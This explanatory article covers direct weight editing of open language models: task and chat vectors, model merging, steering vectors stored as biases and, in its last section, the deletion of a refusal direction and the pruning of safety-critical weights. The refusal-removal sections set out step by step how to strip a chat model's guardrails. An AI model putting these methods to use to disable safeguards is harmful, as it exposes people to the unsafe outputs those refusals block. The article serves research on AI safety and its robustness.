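# Editing the weights of open language models without fine-tuning

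## Weights, activations and what counts as a direct edit

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models. The usual way to change one is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples or rewards. Since 2022, researchers and hobbyists have also found ways to calculate new weights without training. They delete an internal direction that controls a behavior such as refusing harmful requests, store in the weights a vector that pushes the model toward some style or trait, or average the weights of two models into one.

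These methods matter for safety because open models are now strong. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the most capable open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, and that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

What a person can do to a model depends on how much access they have to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three main levels. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as some internal values or the probabilities behind each token. White-box access covers the weights, all internal values, the gradients used in training, and the ability to fine-tune. The categories are not fully settled. *Expanding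 External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access as well, and a developer can offer that through an interface while keeping the weights private. Calculating new weights by hand requires the weight matrices themselves, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

### The residual stream

Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it runs. The weights are the same for every input, while the activations vary by text, layer and token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a list of numbers that runs from the first layer to the last. This list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream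 and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table with one entry for each token in its vocabulary. Every layer then makes two additions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them, for the stream x at one token, in this form:

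x̃ = x + Attention(x and the streams of all earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each of several attention heads computes one vector for every token up to the current one, using that token's stream. The head then mixes these vectors in proportions that depend on how the tokens relate, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. One matrix maps the stream to a layer of neurons, typically four times as wide as the stream. A non-linear function acts on each neuron, and another matrix maps the result back to the stream's width. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

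So the stream is a running sum, and only a few matrices can add to it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, name three kinds for typical current models: the token embedding, the output matrix of each attention layer and the output matrix of each MLP. Some older designs also have a positional embedding, and some models add constant bias terms. What a layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Anyone who wants to keep a signal out of the stream therefore knows which matrices to change. This description leaves out normalization, the rescaling that transformers apply between steps, but Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that in models which normalize a layer's output before adding it, part of a deleted signal can still reach the stream.

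### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The model predicts a token, a loss function measures the error, and the training program works backwards through the layers to find which small change to each weight would reduce that error. It makes those changes and repeats the process many times.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of one such process. Pretraining, the longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly natural text. Training continued on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare the model for long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant in three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs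 of better and worse answers (using direct preference optimization, or DPO), and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including about 47 days before post-training. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.75 million.

Post-training is fine-tuning, and a user who fine-tunes a downloaded model repeats the process on a smaller scale. The user can update every weight or only a few. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known parameter-efficient variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. LoRA still relies on gradients passed back through the network.

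Models learn to refuse during post-training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful prompts. The base model seldom refused, while every checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning onward refused nearly all of them. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar change in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate was 3.9% for the final Instruct model, so the later steps brought no further improvement.

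In supervised tuning, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals, and the model learns to reproduce the refusals. Preference training needs two answers to the same request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gets them by having the model answer each harmful prompt several times. When it produces both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred answer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study in Hausa, suggests that supervised tuning taught the model to refuse in fluent Hausa and preference training taught it when to refuse. Preference training cut refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, and the model still declined every harmful one.

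Safety examples can be a small part of the training mixture. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the safety dataset CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of Olmo 3's 2.1 million supervised examples, about half a percent. Refusals are also repetitive. Labunets shows that when the target answer begins with a given token, the training signal at the last layer includes a push along that token's vector. If most refusals open with the same word, prompts about different harms all push the activations the same way, and refusal ends up concentrated in few directions. This is a possible reason why such a varied behavior might depend on so few directions, though the evidence comes from a single model of one billion parameters.

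### Concepts as directions

The term "direction" here relies on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which has one dimension for each entry of the stream, and the activation lies further along this direction when the concept is more strongly present. One activation can have a position along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high on "tallness," "symmetry," "pyramid" and "peak," and perhaps on "Matterhorn" too.

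*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) studies why training would produce linear representations, using a simplified mathematical model of text in which hidden concepts determine the next token. In that model, the next-token objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent together favor linear representations. Some of the theory's predictions held up in Llama 2. This makes the linear representation hypothesis plausible for real models but doesn't prove it for any particular concept.

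Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A vector added to an activation to strengthen a concept is a different mathematical object from a vector used to read the concept off, even though a computer stores both as lists with the same number of entries. Changing a vector's length changes the effect of adding it, but not the effect of deleting its direction. Evidence that one of these operations works is not automatically evidence that the others do.

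Days of the week are the standard exception. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those for the twelve months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. They correctly answered 125 and 143, respectively, of 144 problems asking which month falls a given number of months after another. When the researchers moved the activation to another point on the circle, the answers shifted accordingly. A circle is two-dimensional, so no single direction represents the concept, but it is still linear in the wider sense that a flat subspace contains it.

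The weekday circle may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around it in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's behavior barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Activations for weekdays in natural text clustered at the seven points, leaving the arcs between them empty. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring.

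Editing requires only a weaker claim. Ostermann and colleagues rely on approximate linear structure that is common and stable enough for an intervention to have a predictable effect. A behavior may still occupy several dimensions. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane, deleting one direction from that plane would flatten the circle to a line but leave much of the information about the day in place.

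### Projection and rank

To project an activation onto a direction is to find its shadow on a line. Take a stream with only two entries, x = (2, 1), and a direction r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying the entries pairwise and adding gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so x reaches two units along r and its shadow is the vector (1.2, 1.6). Subtract the shadow and (0.8, −0.6) remains, a vector at right angles to r. In symbols, the deletion is

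x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

where rᵀx is the sum of products just computed. In OLMo 2 1B, whose stream has 2,048 entries, such a deletion removes one dimension and leaves the 2,047 perpendicular to it untouched.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. A matrix applied to a cloud of points filling a room has rank three if the resulting points still fill a three-dimensional space, rank two if they all land on a plane, and rank one if they all land on a line. A rank-one matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix of rank one can be specified with 4,096 numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

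Editing the weights can have the same effect as deleting a direction from the activations. Suppose a matrix W writes to the stream by turning an intermediate vector z into Wz. Glass and colleagues show that deleting r from the output gives Wz − r(rᵀWz), which equals (W − rrᵀW)z. One can compute W − rrᵀW once and save it in place of W. The new matrix never writes along r, and the model runs as fast as before. The correction rrᵀW is a column times a row, so its rank is one, however large W is. In Young's comparison, the direction-based methods had ranks from one to six, and a method that optimizes each matrix had rank 50.

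### What counts as a direct edit

A direct edit is a change to a model's weights that someone computes from forward passes (ordinary runs of the model, with the activations recorded) or from existing checkpoints, with no end-to-end gradient training. These edits differ from fine-tuning in how the new weights are computed, not in their low rank, which LoRA's corrections share. Ostermann and colleagues contrast fine-tuning, which changes the weights, with prompting, which changes the input, and steering, which changes the activations while the model runs. A direct edit often starts from the same measurements as steering, but like fine-tuning it produces new weights that anyone can copy and share.

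Two kinds of edit are borderline under this definition. The first is merging, which combines the weights of finished models by averaging or arithmetic. The person who merges trains nothing, but the method relies on training that someone else did. Developers also merge, as Ettinger and colleagues did with checkpoints from parallel runs while making Olmo 3. The second is a group of recent edits, including Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, that run a small optimization on each matrix. Young still counts these as free of fine-tuning, and they meet the definition because no error signal travels back through the whole model.

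A method can avoid backpropagation and still count as training. Latif and colleagues restore safety with evolution strategies. At each step, they make 30 randomly altered copies of the model, score the copies' answers and shift the weights toward the better copies. This uses only forward passes, but it is training because it improves the whole model by repeated trial against a reward. Glass and colleagues also used a search, but only over a handful of settings, to tune the strength of some of their edits layer by layer. The directions came from recorded activations, so the result is still a direct edit.

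Direct edits raise three questions for anyone who has a model's weights: do they take less compute than retraining, can they change more of the model's behavior, and do they bypass protections designed to resist retraining?

According to Young, a typical refusal edit needs a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single GPU. That is far less than the 56 days spent training Olmo 3, but a fairer comparison is a short LoRA run, which also needs little compute. Deleting or scaling a direction acts on something the activations already contain, and Glass and colleagues note that amplification cannot produce a feature that was never there. Merging can bring in abilities from another model, provided that somebody has trained one. Some developers now train open models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily remove their safety behavior. This training prepares a model for attackers who use gradients,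 and it may or may not hold against edits made without them.

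## Arithmetic on whole models and steering vectors stored in weights (2022 to 2023)

Two lines of research in 2022 and 2023 suggested that one could add a behavior to a model or subtract it. In the first, researchers subtract the weights of one version of a model from those of another and treat the difference as a behavior that can be transferred between models. In the second, they use the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts in the same way. This difference can also be stored in the weights.

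### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the first line its vocabulary. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights written as one long list, so τ has as many entries as the model has weights. To apply it to a model, one adds a scaled copy:

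θ(new) = θ + λτ

The researchers chose the scale λ by trying values on held-out data. Adding τ to the pre-trained model with λ = 1 only reproduces the fine-tuned model, while λ = −1 moves the weights the same distance in the opposite direction, to values that no training run produced. For example, if a model had just two weights, (1, 2), and fine-tuning changed them to (1.5, 1), the task vector would be (0.5, −1), and subtracting it from the original weights would give (0.5, 3).

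Ilharco and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, less toxic. They first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. A classifier judged the toxicity of 1,000 texts from each version. To check general ability, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

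| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction beat ordinary fine-tuning on clean comments in both columns. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the toxic comments badly, removed the toxicity but also the ability to write. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. The counts are small, though, with subtraction reducing the toxic texts from 48 in a thousand to 8. Subtraction also required training, since the researchers first had to produce the toxic model by fine-tuning.

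Adding task vectors to a model can combine skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, separately on eight classification tasks and added the task vectors to one base model. With two vectors, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and with all eight, the best version kept 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which the researchers suspect is why they interfere so little. For text, they searched 427 public checkpoints for vectors that would improve fine-tuned T5 language models, but the average score on four tasks rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

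The last operation is analogy. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ(C) + τ(B) − τ(A) should approximate the vector for D. For example, someone who has no labeled Yelp reviews can build a model that tells positive ones from negative ones by taking the vector for that task on Amazon reviews, adding the vector for predicting Yelp text and subtracting the one for predicting Amazon text. The smallest T5 model reached 89.9% this way, compared with 88.6% using Amazon labels alone and 91.1% using Yelp labels. In the largest T5 model, the method added 0.1 percentage points.

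### The chat vector

A year later, *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the same subtraction to all of post-training. Meta had published Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat model, and the difference between their weights holds everything Meta's post-training did, including the training to refuse. Huang and colleagues further trained the 13-billion-parameter base model on 3.1 billion tokens to teach it Traditional Chinese, then added the difference to its weights.

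For comparison, they fine-tuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 instructions with answers. GPT-4 gave that model 6.13 out of 10 on a set of 80 questions. The Chinese model with only the chat vector added scored 7.03, and with both the fine-tuning and the vector it scored 7.37. The effect on safety was larger, even though Meta's safety training was mostly in English. On Chinese prompts about insults, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe replies 66.0% of the time, and adding the chat vector cut that to 7.5%. On prompts about crime, the rate fell from 37.5% to 2.5%.

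The chat vector can also shift a model's replies toward English. When Huang and colleagues added it to another Chinese version of Llama, only 20.9% of the replies to safety prompts were in Chinese. Adding half the vector restored the Chinese replies, but unsafe replies to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Half the vector was enough only for a model that already had instruction tuning in Chinese. The chat vector combines several things learned in post-training, and changing λ strengthens or weakens all of them together.

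### Why the models need a common ancestor

The average of two models fine-tuned from the same base is a case of task arithmetic, because it equals the base plus half of each task vector. Averaging can work even though networks are highly non-linear and the midpoint between two good settings of billions of weights could easily be a bad one.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain it through the shape of the loss. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal coordinate for every weight. Pretraining ends in a broad basin. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so all the descendants of one base tend to stay in its basin, and the straight line between two of them stays low. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. The survey gives a bound for the midpoint:

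loss(average model) − average of the two losses ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K limits how fast the slope of the landscape can change, and the last factor is the squared distance between the models. Models that are close together therefore lose little. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that distant models must fail.

When averaging unrelated models fails, the usual cause is that their neurons are in different orders. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 reads the first input, neuron 2 reads the second, and the output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. Swapping the neurons along with their connections gives a second network that computes the same function with its weights in different places. In the average of the two networks, each neuron reads half of each input, and the output weights, 1 and −1, cancel to zero. The averaged network therefore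 outputs zero for every input.

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, and nothing makes two separate training runs produce the same one. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep its order. Before averaging unrelated models, researchers can search for the reordering that best matches one network to the other, but Song and Zheng note that the merged network's activations may still need correcting. Ilharco and colleagues avoided the problem by combining only models that started from the same pre-trained weights.

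### Averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE

Plain weight averaging combines several models into one that takes only as much compute to run as a single model, whereas an ensemble has to run all of them each time and pool their predictions. According to Song and Zheng, merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Each of the methods that followed corrects a flaw in plain averaging.

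SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, deals with shrinkage. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only 0.71, though both parents had length one. SLERP follows the arc between the two vectors instead of the straight line and arrives at (0.71, 0.71), which has length one again. If Ω is the angle between them and t is how far along the arc to go, the formula is

θ(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

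SLERP merges two models at a time. When both come from the same base, the angle between their weights is usually small, so SLERP gives nearly the same result as a plain average.

TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles conflicts between task vectors. Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.8 in one model and lowered it by 0.3 in another. Averaging the two changes would raise it by 0.25, which matches neither. TIES first trims each task vector to its largest entries, since many small changes add little but noise. For each weight, it then checks whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total size, and averages only the changes with that sign. In this example the weight rises by 0.8, which keeps the first model's change and discards the second's.

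DARE, from Yu and colleagues, reduces conflicts between task vectors before a merge. It sets a random share of each vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of the changes, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten, which keeps the expected size of the total change the same. The method relies on fine-tuning being redundant, with the same effect spread over many small changes. The processed vectors can then be merged by averaging or with TIES.

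*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much such repairs improve accuracy on eight image tasks. It lists an average of 48.1% for the unmodified CLIP model, 66.0% for weight averaging, 69.0% for task arithmetic and 72.8% for TIES. Eight separately fine-tuned models averaged 90.5%, well above the best of these merges. None of the methods has a step that protects refusals, and in 2024 researchers began to measure how merging affects them.

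### When subtraction takes too much

Damirchi and colleagues also repeated the toxicity experiment on Llama 2 7B, a larger and newer model than GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on toxic text and subtracted the task vector, once for each of two datasets. Toxicity fell only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen, but from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. The edit also lowered the model's average score on four tests of math, reasoning, knowledge and multilingual questions from 35.9 to 31.5.

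They attribute this to components that task vectors share. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments learns toxicity, but it also changes in ways that nearly any fine-tuning would produce. Subtracting its task vector removes both, so the model's general abilities start to decline before the toxicity is gone.

To separate the two, they compared the toxic vector with those of seven other public fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, on material such as physics books and novels about Rome. For each weight matrix, they looked for directions in which all the vectors they were comparing change the layer's output. Writing P for the projection onto those shared directions, the part peculiar to one task is

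τ(unique) = τ − Pτ

The method deletes several directions at once from the task vector, using the same operation that deletes one direction from a matrix, W − rrᵀW. Subtracting only the unique part lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1 and the RealToxicityPrompts score to 5.9, while the average on the other tests stayed above 34. The decline in general ability also slowed as more models were added to the comparison, as one would expect if shared components caused it.

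So plain negation failed on one of the two toxicity tests and reduced general ability in both cases. This does not overturn the GPT-2 result, which used different data and a much weaker check on ability. It does show that a task vector can contain much more than the name of its source dataset suggests.

### Steering vectors

The second line of work subtracts activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, start from two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the model on each, record the residual stream h just before a chosen layer, and take the difference. While the model processes a user's prompt, they add a multiple of that difference at the same layer:

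h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The method, called activation addition, needs two forward passes and no fine-tuning, and c sets the strength. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, over 90% of the model's texts contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% normally. Controlling toxicity was harder. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while perplexity, used to measure how unnatural the text reads, rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

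A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, criticize the earlier method for working on some behaviors and prompts but not others, and they average over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter, one that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite. The steering vector for a layer L is

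v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where a is the activation at layer L on the answer letter, p is the question, c₊ and c₋ are the two answers, and the sum runs over all |D| questions in the dataset. This is a difference-in-means. Whatever the question contributes is the same on both sides and cancels. The letter itself cancels too, as long as the behavior sits behind A about as often as behind B.

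Panickssery and colleagues add v at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviors in Llama 2 Chat, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In the 13B model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For the answer that refuses, the figures were 0.78, 0.86 and 0.56. Only the sycophancy vector had the opposite effect when added, lowering the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little at these strengths, but larger multiples of the vector made the model's writing worse.

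A task vector for a 7-billion-parameter model has seven billion entries and requires a fine-tuned model, while a steering vector for the same model has 4,096 entries and requires only recorded activations. The steering vector can change less, because it acts only through directions that the later layers already respond to.

### Storing the vector as a bias

Steering as described so far needs special software to change the model's activations while it runs. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) showed a way to avoid this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, which aimed to make models more truthful. They trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-7B and picked the 48 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. In each of these heads, they shifted the activation in the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true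 ones.

The shift is the same for every token. The head's output matrix, Q, is fixed too, and a fixed vector multiplied by a fixed matrix is another fixed vector. All the shifts in a layer therefore add up to one constant, which Li and colleagues store as a bias, a list of numbers that the layer adds to its output:

b = α Σ Q(σd)

The sum runs over the chosen heads in the layer, d is the head's truthful direction, σ is how much its activations normally vary along d, and α is the strength. They later released a Llama 2 chat model edited this way, which runs like any other model.

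The same step works for any constant steering vector. Where a layer would add Wz to the stream x, steering makes the sum

x + Wz + mv = x + (Wz + b), where b = mv

and m is the strength. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) confirms that for a completely free vector it makes no difference whether one adds it to the MLP's output or to the stream just after the MLP. The two places differ once the shift depends on the activations. They also differ in models that normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream, because the normalization would then rescale the bias as well.

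Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a steering vector can be stored in weights. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", while Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat a steering vector as an update to the bias. The disagreement is over whether biases count as weights. A matrix always maps a zero vector to a zero vector, and adding a constant does not, so no change to W can reproduce the offset for every z. Deleting a direction is a linear operation, so it fits inside the existing matrices. A steering vector needs a bias, and many current models, including Llama, have none at that point. Adding one is still a direct edit, but the software that runs the model has to read the new bias.

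It is also very small. Xu and colleagues count one number per output of the layer. For a square matrix in a model 4,096 wide, that is 4,096 numbers, compared with 65,536 for a rank-eight LoRA correction and 16.8 million for the matrix itself.

Storing a steering vector as a bias can change the original method, because a bias acts on every token, including those in the user's prompt. Li and colleagues steer at every position anyway, so their edit is exact. Contrastive activation addition does not steer the prompt, and activation addition steers only a few positions, so a stored version of either is a somewhat different intervention, and the original results need to be checked again. Ostermann and colleagues list being able to switch steering off or adjust it at any moment as one of its advantages, but a stored bias has a fixed strength, and changing it means editing the file again.

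Choosing how strongly to steer is the hard part. Using 5% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 43.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same share of questions reached 36.1%, and putting example answers in the prompt reached 49.5%. Steering also changed the model's output probabilities more than fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.40 compared with 0.01, though the fine-tuning runs mixed in ordinary web text to limit this change. With stronger steering, the model more often answered "I have no comment", which avoids false claims but isn't useful.

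Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As they raised the strength, the model's preference for the target behavior grew linearly and then leveled off, while its answers were most coherent and relevant near zero strength and got worse from there. The curves had similar shapes for steering vectors, LoRA and direct training of one layer's weights. They suggest that a large shift carries activations out of the region where the later layers learned to work. This explanation fits the curves well, but it depends on an assumption about what that region looks like.

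A bias also shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every input, even when the shift isn't needed. *Steer2Edit* (2026) instead uses steering vectors to edit individual components of the model, so the size of the shift depends on the input.

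## Removing the refusal direction from the weights (2024)

Steering with the refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues computed changed which answers Llama 2 picked on multiple-choice questions, but it did not get the model to comply when it wrote its own replies to harmful requests. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post, draws this contrast and describes an edit that did work. The post previewed a June paper by Arditi and colleagues, who deleted one direction from the residual stream at every layer. This removed most refusals in all 13 chat models they tested. They also showed how to write the deletion into the weights.

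### Earlier evidence from pruning

There were already signs that refusals depend on a small part of a model. In February 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked how little of Llama 2 Chat one has to remove before it stops refusing. They borrowed their tools from pruning, which shrinks a network by setting unimportant weights to zero. One of these tools scores each weight w by

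importance(w) = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss on some set of examples. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Wei and colleagues computed it once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers.

Removing the weights that scored highest on the refusals ended the refusals but also cut the model's average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model has to understand a request before it can decline it, so many of the same weights are used for both. The researchers therefore kept every weight that also ranked high on the ordinary instructions. After they zeroed the other high-scoring refusal weights, less than 3% of the model's total, the model refused almost no harmful prompts and its accuracy stayed above 0.5.

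Their other method works on directions and needs only forward passes. For each matrix W, they recorded its outputs on both sets of examples and found the directions that carry most of the output. With Πs as the projection onto the important directions for refusals and Πu as the projection onto those for ordinary answers, they subtracted

ΔW = (I − Πu)ΠsW

The edit removes the part of the output that matters for refusals and is at right angles to what matters for everything else. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it removed the top six refusal directions while protecting the top 96 ordinary ones. The model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful prompts, up from none, and its accuracy was still 0.58.

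Wei and colleagues tested only the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, because few other open models had such thorough safety training. They counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, even if it was incoherent. Freezing the safety-critical weights did little to stop later fine-tuning from removing the refusals. ΔW has the same form as the correction rrᵀW from the projection example, with a matrix of several directions in place of r. Wei and colleagues computed separate directions for each weight matrix, while Arditi and colleagues later used one direction for the whole model.

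### Computing the direction

According to their preview post, Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit, the attention heads and neurons that together produce a refusal. They found its rough outline but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and adding it should cause them.

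"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on five families of chat models: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). Developers had aligned some with supervised fine-tuning alone and others with preference training as well.

To find the direction, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They ran the model on each and recorded the residual stream at the tokens of the chat format that come after the user's instruction. By that point the model has read the whole request but has not started its reply. For each layer l and each of these token positions i, they computed the difference-in-means

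r(i, l) = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

Suppose the stream had only two entries, with an average of (5, 3) for the harmful instructions and (2, −1) for the harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

A 2023 blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives a mathematical reason to find a direction by taking the difference between two averages rather than by training a classifier. The researcher's labels may not match the concept that the model uses. For example, someone might sort prompts by whether they are harmful, while the model represents whether they sound illegal. The post proves that every linear readout of the activations that predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess points at least partly the same way as the difference in means.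 Moving an activation along that difference therefore pushes every such readout the intended way. No other direction of the same length has a better worst case, because some such readout could respond in the opposite way to any part of the movement that lies outside the difference.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, cites a related proof that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess once the two classes have the same average. Deleting the difference-in-means direction makes the averages equal. In the example, (5, 3) and (2, −1) both become (1.76, −1.32). These guarantees hold only for the layer and token where the averages were measured, and a non-linear network might still tell the classes apart. Arditi and colleagues had to establish by experiment that a vector from one layer works at all the others.

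### Choosing one vector

The calculation produces a vector for every combination of layer and token position, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues compared them on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. To save time, they measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with a token that typically opens a refusal, rather than generating whole answers.

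The researchers discarded candidate vectors that failed any of several checks, then chose the one whose deletion reduced refusals of the harmful instructions the most. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, and deleting it had to leave the model's output on harmless instructions nearly unchanged, as measured by KL divergence. They also excluded vectors from the last fifth of the layers, where deleting a direction might only block the opening words of a refusal.

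### Testing the direction by deletion and addition

In the deletion test, the researchers scaled the chosen vector to length one and called it r. They then removed each activation's component along r, at every token and after both the attention and the MLP step of every layer. They ran the models on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted refusals by searching the replies for typical phrases, and used a safety classifier from Meta to check for harmful content, because a model can stop apologizing and still write something harmless or useless. Refusals dropped sharply in every model, and unsafe replies became common.

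In the addition test, the researchers gave the models harmless instructions and added the vector at full length, but only at the layer it came from. This shifts the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one, as in the example, where (2, −1) + (3, 4) = (5, 3). The models then refused most of the harmless instructions. In the preview post, which used a slightly different form of addition, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that this would be unethical.

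The model rarely refuses without the direction, and adding the direction makes it refuse even when nothing in the prompt is harmful. The direction is therefore both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Either result alone would be weak evidence. A direction whose deletion stops refusals could be one of several things a refusal needs, or something the model needs for any sensible reply, and a direction that causes refusals when added could be one of many independent triggers.

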